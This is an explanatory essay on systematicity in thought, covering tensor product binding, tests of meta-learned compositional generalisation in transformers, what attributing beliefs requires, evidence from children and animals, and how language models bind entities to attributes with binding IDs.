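Suppose a system can represent that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Evans would deny that it has the thought that John loves Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn could grant that it has this thought, but add that no natural mind is like that. Observation could therefore prove Fodor and Pylyshyn wrong, for instance if biologists found many animals with such punctate minds, whereas Evans would say that those animals don't think.

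Evans's position seems to free connectionists from having to explain systematicity. If nothing counts as a thought unless it recombines, then thoughts are systematic by definition. Lormand answers by introducing *pseudothoughts*, which are exactly like thoughts except that they don't recombine. Someone who accepts Evans's condition still has to explain why people have thoughts and never mere pseudothoughts. This seems right, because defining thoughts as recombinable doesn't explain why people have them.

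### Smolensky's tensor products

Paul Smolensky accepted that symbolic systems are automatically systematic and that making a network systematic takes ingenuity. He tried to find a way to do it. In *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987), he described a method for recording which thing fills which role, and he developed it in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990).

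Suppose a network represents John by the vector (1, 2) and Mary by (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John, so the sum doesn't record who loves whom. This is the problem of *binding*, or keeping track of what goes with what. Smolensky's solution is to give the roles vectors too:

lover = (0.6, 0.8)  
loved = (0.8, −0.6)

To bind John to the role of lover, multiply each number in John's vector by each number in the lover vector. This operation is called the *outer product*, written ⊗, and here it gives a grid of two rows and two columns. Do the same for Mary and the role of loved, and add the two grids:

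| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John ⊗ lover | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| Mary ⊗ loved | 2.4, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Sum: John loves Mary | 3, −1 | 2, 1 |

To find out who does the loving, multiply the sum by the lover vector, one row at a time:

3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1  
2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

The result, (1, 2), is the vector for John. Multiplying by the loved vector in the same way gives (3, 1), the vector for Mary. If Mary loves John instead, the rows of the sum are (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4), and multiplying by the lover vector gives the vector for Mary.

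This works because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so multiplying by one of them cancels everything bound to the other. Penn notes in *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* that linear independence can also be enough, meaning that neither vector is a multiple of the other. The network then has to retrieve with suitably adjusted vectors.

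A network that binds in this way can combine any filler with any role, so if it has a vector for Harry, it can represent Harry as lover or as loved. There is also some evidence that people generalise like this. *Systematicity*, which combines psychological data with simulations, found that people generalised on the basis of structure, as Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. Networks based on tensors generalised to the same degree, but two widely used types of network did not.

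In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin raised two objections. One is that the sum doesn't contain its parts. A classical symbol for "John loves Mary" physically contains a symbol for John, which can therefore affect what happens next. The sum above contains the numbers 3, −1, 2 and 1, and neither John's vector nor Mary's is a row or column of it. We can compute their vectors from the sum, but Fodor and McLaughlin held that parts which aren't present can't cause anything.

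They also objected that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, not why minds have to be. Someone could build a network that binds John to the role of lover but never to the role of beloved.

But someone could also build a symbol system in which only Ann can do the introducing. If classicists may appeal to what happens by default, so may Smolensky, since a network with a general way of multiplying fillers by roles needs extra machinery to exclude John from one of the roles. Smolensky still has a difficulty, because he built in the multiplication himself and nothing about networks in general leads us to expect it.

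Whether the parts are present is harder to settle. Tim van Gelder argued that a representation can be built from parts without containing them side by side in the way a written sentence contains its words. Lormand thinks that tensor products, analysed carefully, do have syntactic parts and so implement a language of thought. He therefore puts Smolensky on the opposite horn of the dilemma from the one where Fodor and McLaughlin put him. Several other networks followed, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether any met the challenge.

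Transformers have no built-in tensor product, but some language models learn vectors, called *binding IDs*, that mark an entity and its attribute as a pair.

### Is thought systematic at all?

*Connectionism and the language of thought* recounts that some connectionists rejected the challenge, rather than building systematic networks, because they thought the regularities were spurious. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, argues that even language, the standard example, isn't systematic in the usual sense. The claim has to be that words of the same kind are interchangeable, since nobody expects to replace a noun with a verb. But "put" and "stow" are both transitive verbs, and we can say "John stowed his gear" but not "John put his gear". Similarly, we can say "Alice showed Martha the book" but not "Alice described Martha the book".

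One could respond by dividing the kinds more finely, so that "put" and "stow" no longer belong together. Johnson replies that if we do this for every exception, systematicity becomes trivial, because it then means only that words are interchangeable when they behave alike. The finer kinds also give worse linguistic explanations. We can say "the meat boiled" and "Mary ate", but not "the meat ate", or "Mary boiled" in the sense that she boiled something. With "cook", we can say both "the meat cooked" and "Mary cooked". Linguists explain this by placing "cook" in two overlapping kinds of verb. Putting the three verbs into three separate kinds would not explain why "cook" behaves like each of the others.

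If we could divide words into kinds however we liked, we could also defend any network against the charge that it isn't systematic. Suppose a network accepts "John loves Sue" but rejects "Sue loves John". We could say it has learned a perfectly systematic language in which "John" and "Sue" are words of different kinds. Clapp and Duhau's defence of the bee has the same problem.

It is less clear what Johnson's examples show about thought. "John put his gear" is bad English, but English speakers can easily think that John put his gear somewhere. Johnson answers that philosophers have given only two reasons for believing that thought is systematic: that language is, and that the claim seems obvious. He distrusts both. If there is a language of thought, it may have odd gaps, as every natural language does.

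Brian McLaughlin, Fodor's co-author in the reply to Smolensky, has defended the premise by spelling out what systematicity is. He maintains that thought is plainly systematic once this is clear, and that connectionists still have to explain its systematicity. Johnson is probably right that nobody has stated a general law covering every kind of thought. But his best examples depend on the quirks of particular words, and thoughts formed by substituting one person for another are among the least likely to involve such quirks.

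### Lake and Baroni's trained network

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They used a standard transformer and relied on training to make it systematic.

They trained it on *episodes*, each with its own miniature language. Some words in the language stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "dax" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "dax blicket" means three red discs. The network sees some phrases together with the discs they stand for, and then has to produce the discs for a new phrase. Since the words change their meanings between episodes, memorising that "dax" is red doesn't help. The network has to learn how to work out a new language from examples, which is why Lake and Baroni called the method *meta-learning for compositionality*. After training, the network's weights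 stay fixed, so it can learn a new language only by processing the examples in its input.

Lake and Baroni's main test used three operations. *Thrice* repeats a colour three times, *surround* puts one colour on both sides of another, and *after* reverses the order of the phrases on either side of it. One colour word appeared in the examples only by itself, and the network had to combine it with the operations. Lake and Baroni reported that their method matched or exceeded the systematic generalisation of human volunteers, who had received no such training, and they described one version of the network as perfectly systematic. The large language model GPT-4 scored 58% on the task.

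Goodale and Mascarenhas took the version with the best results and varied the tests. They found failures at three levels.

The first level is within a single language. They kept Lake and Baroni's examples, generated 100 new test phrases, and tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24, and never right on 25. One of the difficult phrases amounts to "red surround yellow after yellow thrice", where yellow is the colour the examples show only by itself. The correct answer is three yellow discs followed by red, yellow, red. The network gave this answer for 46% of the assignments, or 70% if we also accept an answer that comes from grouping the words differently.

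Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas in correspondence that they shuffle the order of the examples, in case the failure was specific to one order. Shuffling raised the figures to 64% and 86%. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that a systematic network shouldn't depend on the order.

They also point out that the network had succeeded in the original test on a very similar phrase, one that used the held-out colour in all three places. The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the answer to that phrase is six discs of the same colour, so a network that confused their order would still have been right. For the same reason, the original success was weak evidence of systematicity.

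At the second level, they compared languages that differ only in which words go with which colours. With the original order of examples, the network got the difficult phrase right 62% of the time when green was the held-out colour and 16% of the time when it was yellow, although the pairing is arbitrary and should make no difference. Shuffling the examples reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

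The third level concerns new operations. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn from examples to repeat a disc any number of times in that range, though less reliably for higher numbers. It couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times, or to leave a single disc as it was. It failed even to copy such answers when they were among its examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network without any operations of length four, and it could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, although its training had included both shorter and longer operations.

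Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, reached a similar conclusion by checking how new the original tests were. If we ignore operation names and colours, 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of operations that had already appeared in the 100,000 training episodes. Some of the network's success could therefore come from memory. Its accuracy on the worst test episode was 41%, partly because it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice".

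These results show that the network isn't perfectly systematic. It had never had to produce more than eight discs, so its trouble with nine may reflect a limit on length. Its failure to learn "four times" from examples and its sensitivity to colour are harder to explain away. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test people on their new phrases, though they strongly suspect that people would do better.

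They conclude that current networks without special built-in constraints don't behave systematically. Their experiments tested only one training method on one artificial task with a tiny vocabulary, so they don't support such a general claim. GPT-4's score is also too old to be a guide to current language models. Russin and colleagues are more hopeful about meta-learning. They argue that it can enable networks to generalise to new combinations, and that ordinary training on large amounts of text may be a kind of meta-learning.

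### From behaviour to representation

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even a perfect score wouldn't have met the challenge, because Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that networks could behave systematically. Lake and Baroni measured the network's answers but didn't identify anything inside it that guarantees or explains them.

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, distinguish *behavioural systematicity*, which is giving right answers across recombined cases by any means, from *representational systematicity*, which is giving those answers by recombining the same reusable internal parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about representations, but Vegner and colleagues find that the benchmarks researchers offer in response mostly test behaviour.

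The tests also differ in how much recombination they require. Vegner and colleagues classify them with a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A system with *weak* systematicity can handle new combinations of words if it has encountered each word in the same grammatical position before. *Quasi-systematicity* extends this to sentences embedded in other sentences. A system with *strong* systematicity can also use a word in a position where it has never encountered that word. For example, it can understand "Mary loves John" after encountering "Mary" only as the object of "loves".

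Many tests that look demanding are near the bottom of this scale. SCAN, Lake and Baroni's 2018 benchmark, has 20,910 commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", which a network has to translate into sequences of actions. In the easiest version, the network trains on a random selection of commands and is tested on the rest. Even when 98% of the commands are withheld, every test command without an "and" appears in the training set about eight times on average, usually as part of a longer command. In a harder version, the training set contains "run" only by itself, and the network has to translate "run twice and jump". But other researchers have argued that networks can do well on SCAN with simple modelling tricks that require no structured representations.

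Animal psychologists have had the same problem. In one task, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Mike Young and colleagues demonstrated that some animals that seemed to understand sameness were responding only to how varied the items were.

If a model passes a test that really demands systematic behaviour, Vegner and colleagues count this as evidence of systematic representations for anyone who accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning. Researchers would have to look inside the model to confirm that it has them. If it didn't, Vegner and colleagues think it would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas would presumably disagree, since their lookup table behaves systematically without reusable parts and explains nothing. But the table works only because someone listed all four sentences in advance. Fodor and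 Pylyshyn would find it much harder to dismiss a model that understood Gz and Hz after encountering Fz once, but had no reusable part for z.

When a model fails, we can't tell from its answers whether it lacks the relevant representations or can't use them. A distracted child may fail to search for a hidden toy despite knowing that it still exists. Similarly, one component of a network may represent its subject matter systematically, but a later component may distort the result before it reaches the output.

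## What it means to attribute any belief to any agent

A belief attribution is a thought, so Evans's generality constraint applies to it. In "Anna believes the cup is blue", Anna is the individual, and believing that the cup is blue is the property. Someone who can think this and can think of Ben should therefore be able to think that Ben believes the cup is blue. The constraint also applies to the embedded thought that the cup is blue. It therefore requires that anyone who really attributes beliefs be able to attribute any belief they can formulate to any agent they can identify.

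### Twenty attributions from nine parts

Four agents and five contents make a grid of twenty attributions. Suppose a system has learned eight of them from stories, and a researcher has held out the other twelve.

| | The cup is blue | The cup is green | The key is in the drawer | The shop is shut | Seven is even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | learned | | learned | | |
| Ben | learned | learned | | | |
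| Carla | | learned | | learned | |
| Dev | | | learned | | learned |

The eight include every agent and every content at least once. A system with nine reusable parts, and a general way of representing that someone believes something, can therefore handle all 20. If a new story states that Carla believes the cup is blue, this system can work out what she will say about its colour. A system with a list has an entry for Carla believing the cup is green but none for her believing it is blue. It may not answer, or it may use the closest entry and answer green.

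The two systems would also fail differently, as in Goodale and Mascarenhas's comparison of separate symbols with a lookup table. A system that lost its part for Carla would lose five attributions, while a list could lose any one entry and keep the other 19.

The content of a belief can itself be another belief, as in "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue". This gives 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 further attributions, or 60 if we leave out those in which people think about their own beliefs. The same nine parts cover all of them, while a list would need 80 new entries. Adding a third agent would take another 320.

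The researcher has to draw up the grid without relying on how the system itself represents things. Clapp and Duhau imagine a creature that thinks in a list of sentences with no parts. Because these sentences can't be recombined, the creature trivially satisfies a principle that requires it to manage every recombination its own system allows. A grid drawn up in English, by contrast, has a row for Carla and a column for the blue cup whether or not the system has a part for either.

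A person can meet the demand without knowing what Carla thinks about the cup, as long as they can store and use that information once told. *Intensionality is more cognitively demanding than false belief in adults* (Yeung and Cheung, 2024) distinguishes inferring a belief from storing it and using it.

### Five requirements

The first requirement is *change of agent*. An attributor who can think that Anna believes the key is in the drawer must be able to think the same of Ben or the plumber. The attributor passes if, on learning that the plumber put the key there, she expects him to look in the drawer. A system fails if it predicts where Sally will look for her marble but can't predict where a plumber will look when he replaces Sally in the story.

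*Change of content* covers beliefs that the attributor considers false or absurd. Someone who knows that seven is odd passes if she can attribute to Dev the belief that seven is even, and expects him to say that two children can share seven sweets equally without cutting any. A system fails if it corrects Dev's belief and reports that he believes seven is odd.

In an *exchange of roles*, the same parts trade places, so "Anna thinks Ben is lying" becomes "Ben thinks Anna is lying". An attributor passes if she expects Anna to distrust Ben in the first case and Ben to distrust Anna in the second. A system fails if it records only that Anna, Ben, thinking and lying occur together. The plain sum of John's and Mary's vectors had the same flaw, since it didn't record who loved whom.

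*Embedding* puts one attribution inside another. Suppose the cup is red, Ben thinks it is green, and Anna thinks Ben thinks it is blue. An attributor passes if she can say that Anna expects Ben to name blue. A system that answers "green" has reported Ben's belief instead of Anna's belief about it.

The last requirement is to keep track of *conflicting beliefs*, as when Anna believes a cup is blue and Ben believes the same cup is green. An attributor passes if she can answer questions about either person's belief in any order. A system that can store only one believed colour per cup fails, because Ben's belief overwrites Anna's.

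Each of these requirements needs a setting for the three matters that Clapp and Duhau say any generality constraint leaves open:

| | Ability | Entertaining | Substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of agent | Can do it now | Knowing what the agent would say or do | Every believer the attributor can identify |
| Change of content | Can do it now | Knowing some of what the agent would say or do | Every content the attributor can formulate |
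| Exchange of roles | Can do it now | Knowing how the two cases differ | Every sensible reordering of the same parts |
| Embedding | Now for two agents, in principle for more | Knowing what one agent expects of the other | Every agent in either position |
| Conflicting beliefs | Can do it while retaining the other attribution | Knowing what each agent would say or do | Every pair of agents, with any two conflicting contents |

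I use a moderately demanding standard throughout for what counts as entertaining an attribution. Entertaining one can't require full knowledge of what would make it true, because Anna is a character in an example and nobody knows who she is. Clapp and Duhau make the same complaint about "John loves Mary". The standard has to be looser still for absurd contents, since nothing would make it true that seven is even, and Dev's belief has no settled consequences beyond the first few.

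Clapp and Duhau show that Fodor and Pylyshyn's own examples of systematicity only reorder the words already in a sentence. A short sentence has few reorderings, so requiring every substitution demands little when the substitutions only exchange roles. Evans's constraint deals with thoughts one at a time, so conflicting beliefs add a requirement that it lacks. A system could make all 20 attributions correctly one at a time and still confuse two that occur in the same story.

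### The self as one agent among others

Strawson's argument about depression also applies to belief. If "believes the cup is blue" is a predicate at all, its range includes other people as well as the speaker. An attributor who can identify herself therefore has a fifth row in her grid, for herself, which makes 25 attributions in total.

A system can report its own beliefs correctly without showing that it represents itself as an agent with beliefs. In *The Varieties of Reference*, Evans pointed out that people don't usually look inward to find out what they believe. Someone who wants to know whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about the state of the world. A system could follow the same procedure by putting "I believe" in front of whatever it would assert anyway. Evans held that to understand "I believe", a thinker must also conceive of believing as something that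 others can do.

Two cases show how the procedure differs from the understanding. In one, the thinker used to believe the cup was blue and has just seen that it is red. She can tell what she believes now by looking at the cup, but to say what she believed this morning she has to treat her earlier self much as she would treat Anna. In the other, Ben mistakenly thinks that she believes the cup is blue, which makes her part of what someone else believes.

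A person can also make the opposite mistake and treat everyone else as herself. As Heal points out in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994), she may imagine that the cup is blue to work out what Ben will do, but she has to begin and end with a thought about Ben. Otherwise she has lost track of the difference between his mind and hers.

### Whatever one can think, one can attribute

Requiring belief attributions to extend to any content would be unreasonable if we learned about beliefs one subject at a time. Heal gives the best reason to think we don't. She is a founder of *simulation theory*, whose modern form dates from papers she and Robert Gordon published in 1986, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*. Its rival, *theory theory*, holds that we understand other people by using an unspoken theory of how mental states interact.

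Heal argues that the ability to think about thoughts extends the ability to think about what they are about. She contrasts this with the picture behind theory theory, in which thoughts are simply another kind of object. If that were right, knowing about bank rates might be as useless for dealing with someone's thoughts about bank rates as it is for dealing with babies, and we would need a separate body of knowledge about those thoughts. Someone who wonders what would happen if rates rose uses the same skills as someone who judges that they have risen, plus some extra sophistication. Heal thinks the same is true of someone who considers what a banker thinks about rates.

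Strictly, this is the converse of what the demand needs. If attributing a thought requires the ability to think it, then nobody can attribute a thought they cannot think, but they might still be unable to attribute some of the thoughts they can think. Heal's account of the extra sophistication supplies what is missing. She is willing to include in it a grasp of general notions, such as belief and desire, and of general truths, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. None of these concerns any particular subject, so an attributor who has them can apply them to whatever she can think about.

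A complete theory would have to specify what someone with any particular set of beliefs and desires would conclude on any subject. Nobody has written down how people decide which of the countless things they know bear on a question, a difficulty that artificial intelligence researchers call the *frame problem*. Theory theorists have to suppose that every child has already learned the solution. Heal thinks it is more plausible that we consider the subject ourselves and attribute our conclusion to the other person, though she concedes that she hasn't shown such a theory to be impossible.

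Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, reply with a case in which someone attributes beliefs that he can't think himself. Jack hears that Pam believes that Sam's "karma has been prigilated to his nsisim". He doesn't understand the words. But once he has heard enough of her other beliefs, including that people in this condition lack a certain protection and that a hostile being is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear", he can infer that Pam believes Sam will lose his "Clear". They report Heal's answer that Jack does share the logical form of Pam's thoughts.

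Jack isn't a counterexample to the demand, because it sets only a minimum for what a thinker can attribute. But he shows how little a correct verbal answer can require. He knows which sentences Pam would accept, so he would get full marks on a test that scores only sentences, but he wouldn't know what she was looking for if she ran out of the room to fetch a nsisim.

### Tracking beliefs without representing them

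Not every creature that keeps track of what others believe has to represent beliefs. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, compare this to avoiding toxic food. A person with no idea of toxins can avoid most of them by avoiding food that smells foul. They ask whether belief has something like a smell, and construct an answer from four principles:

1. Bodily movements have goals.
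2. An agent can act on an object only if she has *encountered* it, which means roughly that it was near her, in the light and not behind a barrier.
3. An agent *registers* an object at the place where she last encountered it, and she has to register it correctly for her action to succeed.
4. An agent acts as if the object were in the place where she registers it.

These principles are enough for the false-belief task. Sally last encountered the marble in her basket, so she registers it there. Anne moves it, which makes the registration incorrect, and by the fourth principle Sally will go to the basket. An observer can predict this without understanding that Sally represents the world in a certain way, because registration is only a relation between an agent, an object and a place.

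Registrations can be recombined. Twelve parts (four agents, three objects and five places) give 60 registrations. An observer who uses them can replace one agent with another, and can keep track of two agents who register the same marble in different places. She can also swap some roles, representing either Anna as registering Ben in the kitchen or Ben as registering Anna there. Testing her on held-out combinations of these parts would therefore not reveal that she has no concept of belief.

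She is limited in which contents she can attribute. Butterfill and Apperly allow that registration could cover other properties besides location, so she may be able to attribute a registration that the cup is blue. But an agent can't register that every cup is blue, or register a ghost in the attic if there has never been a ghost. One registration also can't contain another, which rules out embedding and the exchange about lying, because thinking that Ben is lying involves thinking that he doesn't believe what he says.

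The limit of registration most useful for experiments concerns identity. Suppose Charly and Samantha are the same woman, but Mitch doesn't know it. He can believe that Charly is in Baltimore without believing that Samantha is. Registration doesn't allow this, because it relates Mitch to the woman herself. If he registers Charly in Baltimore, he registers Samantha there, just as anyone standing to the left of Charly is standing to the left of Samantha. An observer who had only the concept of registration couldn't understand why Mitch, who knows where Charly is, keeps searching for Samantha.

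We must measure recombination against what the attributor can think. If a creature can think that every cup is blue, or that Charly isn't Samantha, but can attribute only beliefs about where things are, it fails the requirement on content, however freely it recombines those beliefs. Weiskopf, in *The architecture of higher thought*, similarly treats free recombination as one of three independent marks of conceptual thought. Another is the ability to represent things that no specialised system for perception, action or number could, such as an allusion to Dante.

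### Evidence from people and animals

Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, argue that people have both kinds of mindreading. A fast system, present from infancy, uses registrations or something like them, and a slower, later-developing system represents beliefs. If so, even adults' quick, unreflective responses should go wrong when a belief concerns an object's identity.

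In one experiment, a robot is blue on one side and red on the other. An agent who likes blue sees a blue robot go into one box, and then sees what looks like a different, red robot leave it for a second box. She should expect the blue robot to still be in the first box. Four-year-olds and most adults said so when asked, but their eyes went to the second box, where the robot was. The same participants looked in the right place when the false belief was only about location. Another study found a similar pattern in toddlers, who took an adult's false belief into account when helping him find an object that had moved, but not when a toy rabbit had turned into a carrot behind his back.

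Adults are slower to count the dots they can see when a figure in the picture sees a different number of dots, but they aren't slowed when the figure sees a 6 where they see a 9. This fits a fast system that registers which objects someone sees but not how those objects look to that person.

On the rival view, infants already have the concept of belief, and three-year-olds fail the spoken task because choosing an answer overloads them. The best evidence for this view is a study in which a thief replaced a rattling toy with a silent one. Infants of 17 months looked longer when the two toys looked different, as if they had expected the thief to fool the owner. Low and colleagues doubt this reading because the thief could have taken a rattling toy from a closed box known to contain at least three. The thief's behavior was therefore odd, but we can't infer from that how the infants interpreted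 it.

Both views may be trying to explain too much, because many of the infant findings have failed to replicate. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) found that 18-month-olds had no clear expectation about what an agent with a false belief would do. They suggest that infants this age may track who knows and who doesn't, but not what anyone believes. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) concluded that a well-known looking test can't assess whether two-year-olds understand false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) tested only whether people look differently when an agent is knowledgeable than when it is ignorant. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers' looks did not differ as predicted. If these results hold, toddlers may do less than even the fourth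 principle allows. The adult results on identity are better evidence for a system with limited contents.

Some animals seem sensitive to the agent position. Butterfill and Apperly describe an experiment in which scrub-jays hid food in front of one bird and then more food in front of another. When the first bird was present again, the jays moved the food it had seen them hide and left the rest alone. Jays that tracked only whether somebody had been watching would have had no reason to prefer one store to the other. Registering who last encountered which food would explain the choice, but so would a simple rule of re-hiding food somewhere the present competitor hasn't seen it, as Derek Penn and colleagues have argued. In another study, however, only jays that had stolen food themselves re-hid what others had seen, and a rule about behaviour doesn't easily explain that.

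A low-ranking chimpanzee was more willing to approach food if a dominant rival hadn't seen where the experimenter put it, or had seen it hidden but not later moved. In the second case the rival had encountered the food, so the second principle can't explain the chimpanzee's greater willingness. The third principle can, because the rival's registration is incorrect. Neither result requires the chimpanzee to attribute a belief to the rival.

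Familiar tasks are also a problem for claims about apes. Research has found that bonobos point out hidden food more often to a person who doesn't know where it is. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the bonobos had already learned in training that a person who saw the food hidden would hand it over without any pointing. They may have pointed only when it could help them get the food.

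### Would the demand disqualify people?

A standard for attributing beliefs would be too strict if ordinary people failed it, and they do fail some versions. Yeung and Cheung, for example, told 35 adults about a man who never held more than one belief about an object. They then said that an object was both a fork and a spoon, and that the man thought it was a fork. The adults had to reject a picture of him thinking of a spoon, and were right 77% of the time. When he falsely thought it was a knife, they were right 83% of the time. The text stated his belief, so the adults didn't have to infer it.

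These errors don't seem to show that the adults lacked a concept of belief. The same adults scored only 63% on the filler questions, most of which were about what the object really was, so many had probably stopped paying close attention.

An average score also doesn't show whether a person can recombine the agents and beliefs. Someone who gets each of the 20 attributions right four times in five scores 80%, and so does someone who always gets 16 right and the other four wrong. The first person is careless but can attribute any of the beliefs to any of the agents. The second can't make four of the attributions, so only she violates the demand. We need the score for each pairing to tell them apart.

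William Fabricius argues that children have no concept of belief until six or seven, and that four-year-olds only apply the rule that anyone who missed part of the events will get things wrong. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, respond with results from stories about two agents, one with a true belief and one with a false belief. A child using Fabricius's rule would get only one of the two agents right, as would a child using the simpler rule that everyone acts on the facts. Children who had passed a separate false-belief test did well on both agents.

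Fabricius replied that the older children had raised the average, since the four-and-a-half-year-olds scored 55%, no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko pointed out that the 55% figure includes children who had failed the separate test. Among those who had passed, every age group scored at least 75%. This analysis was exploratory, but it is fairly good evidence that many four-year-olds can handle two agents at once.

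It is less clear which belief contents children can attribute. Several studies that Yeung and Cheung cite found that children don't understand beliefs about objects with two identities until age six or seven. Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues used a simpler task, with a pen that was also a rattle, and found that it was no harder for children than an ordinary false-belief task.

The age at which children begin to attribute false beliefs also varies between societies. *Understanding others' preferences* reports repeated findings that children in Samoa don't do so until adolescence, along with one study that found otherwise. Samoan adults consider it inappropriate to speculate about what others think, which may discourage children from doing so aloud. If that is the reason, the children may have the resources for such thoughts but rarely use them, which would still meet Evans's requirement that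 they have the resources.

Infants probably do fail. That seems right to me, since registration was designed to explain how they could anticipate people's actions without attributing beliefs to them.

Excusing a failure as a lapse of attention or a confusing question is risky, because the same excuse could be made for a system that really has gaps. The excuse needs support from a version of the task that removes the supposed obstacle. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that younger children passed as often as older ones when they didn't have to set aside their own knowledge of where the object was. Rakoczy and Schidelko's stories remove a different obstacle by adding a second agent. This gives children more to remember, so they should do worse if they are barely coping. They did better, presumably because a question about a true belief makes more sense when somebody else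 in the story has a false one.

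## How transformers bind entities to attributes

To recombine agents and beliefs, a model must keep track of which agent holds which belief. Researchers have mostly studied this ability with simpler pairs, such as people and where they live. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, use a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and ask which city Bob lives in.

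A model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand and store that fact in its weights. But if a text says that Bob lives in Thailand, the model has to get this from the text and hold it in its activations, since the next text might put him in France. If it kept track only of which names and countries had come up, it couldn't tell who lives where. Keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity is called the binding problem, and it arises whenever a text describes two or more things of the same kind.

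### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model marks an entity and its attribute with a shared *binding ID*. The ID works like the number on a cloakroom ticket, which matches a coat to its owner but carries no information about either. For example, the model marks Alice and France with one ID, and Bob and Thailand with another. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country whose ID matches his.

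On their account, the model attaches an ID by simple addition:

vector at an entity = vector for the entity + entity half of ID k  
vector at an attribute = vector for the attribute + attribute half of ID k

Here k is 1 for the first pair in the text and 2 for the second. The two halves of an ID are different vectors, but the model treats them as a match.

Plain addition failed for John and Mary because it put both into a single vector. In a transformer, each name and country has its own token, so each sum contains one word and one ID, and the model doesn't need the multiplication in Smolensky's tensor products.

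Two predictions follow from this account, and Feng and Steinhardt tested both on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. One is *factorizability*. If the vector at "France" contains only France and the first ID, then replacing it with the vector for the first country in another text, such as Italy, should make the model answer as if Alice lived in Rome, while still placing Bob in Bangkok. The model did this. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors for both the first name and the first country, the model paired the new name with the new country, and its answers about Alice were close to random.

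The other prediction is *position independence*, meaning that the ID should determine the pairs wherever the vectors are in the text. In the models studied, each layer recomputes positions, so a researcher can make a stored vector appear to be somewhere else. Swapping the apparent positions of Alice and Bob changed almost nothing. Swapping those of the countries made the country that now seemed to come later somewhat more likely as an answer for both people. This effect was small, and it isn't what we would expect if position determined the pairs.

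### Swapping the IDs

The model's activations contain only the sum, so an ID can't be read directly, but Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two IDs. They averaged the vectors at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first country. The countries vary from text to text, so they cancel out and leave the second ID minus the first. Adding this difference to the vector at "France" gives France the second ID, and subtracting it from the vector at "Thailand" gives Thailand the first.

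The table shows each word's ID after each change and how often the model still gave the answer about Alice that the original text supports.

| IDs exchanged | Alice | France | Bob | Thailand | Accuracy for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Countries | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.00 |
| People | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

The results for Bob were nearly the same. An accuracy of zero means that the model consistently gave Alice the other person's city. If the change had merely damaged the model's record of who lives where, the model would have guessed, and its accuracy would have been about 0.5. Exchanging both sets of IDs changes twice as many vectors as exchanging one, yet it restores the original answers because Alice and France match again. Random vectors of the same length had no real effect.

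Feng and Steinhardt also created new IDs by mixing the ones they had measured. The model could use these too if the IDs of the two pairs were far enough apart, but accuracy fell to about 50% when they were close together. So the model has a continuous range of IDs rather than a fixed set, and it confuses neighbouring ones.

### Other tasks and an exception

If a binding ID carries no information about what it marks, an ID measured on one kind of pair should work for another. Feng and Steinhardt took texts about three people and three capitals, removed the IDs, and substituted ID differences from other tasks. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

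| Where the IDs came from | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| All the names first, then all the countries | 0.87 |
| People and the food they like | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

IDs from sentences such as "The square is green" work fairly well for people and countries. The biographies did worst, but each one is a whole sentence, and the method measures the ID at a single word.

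"Anna believes the cup is blue" relates an agent, an object and a property. Feng and Steinhardt also tested three-part texts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." Swapping the binding IDs reversed the model's answers almost perfectly, whichever part the question was about. In each test, though, one of the three parts was the same in both sentences, so the model only had to bind the other two.

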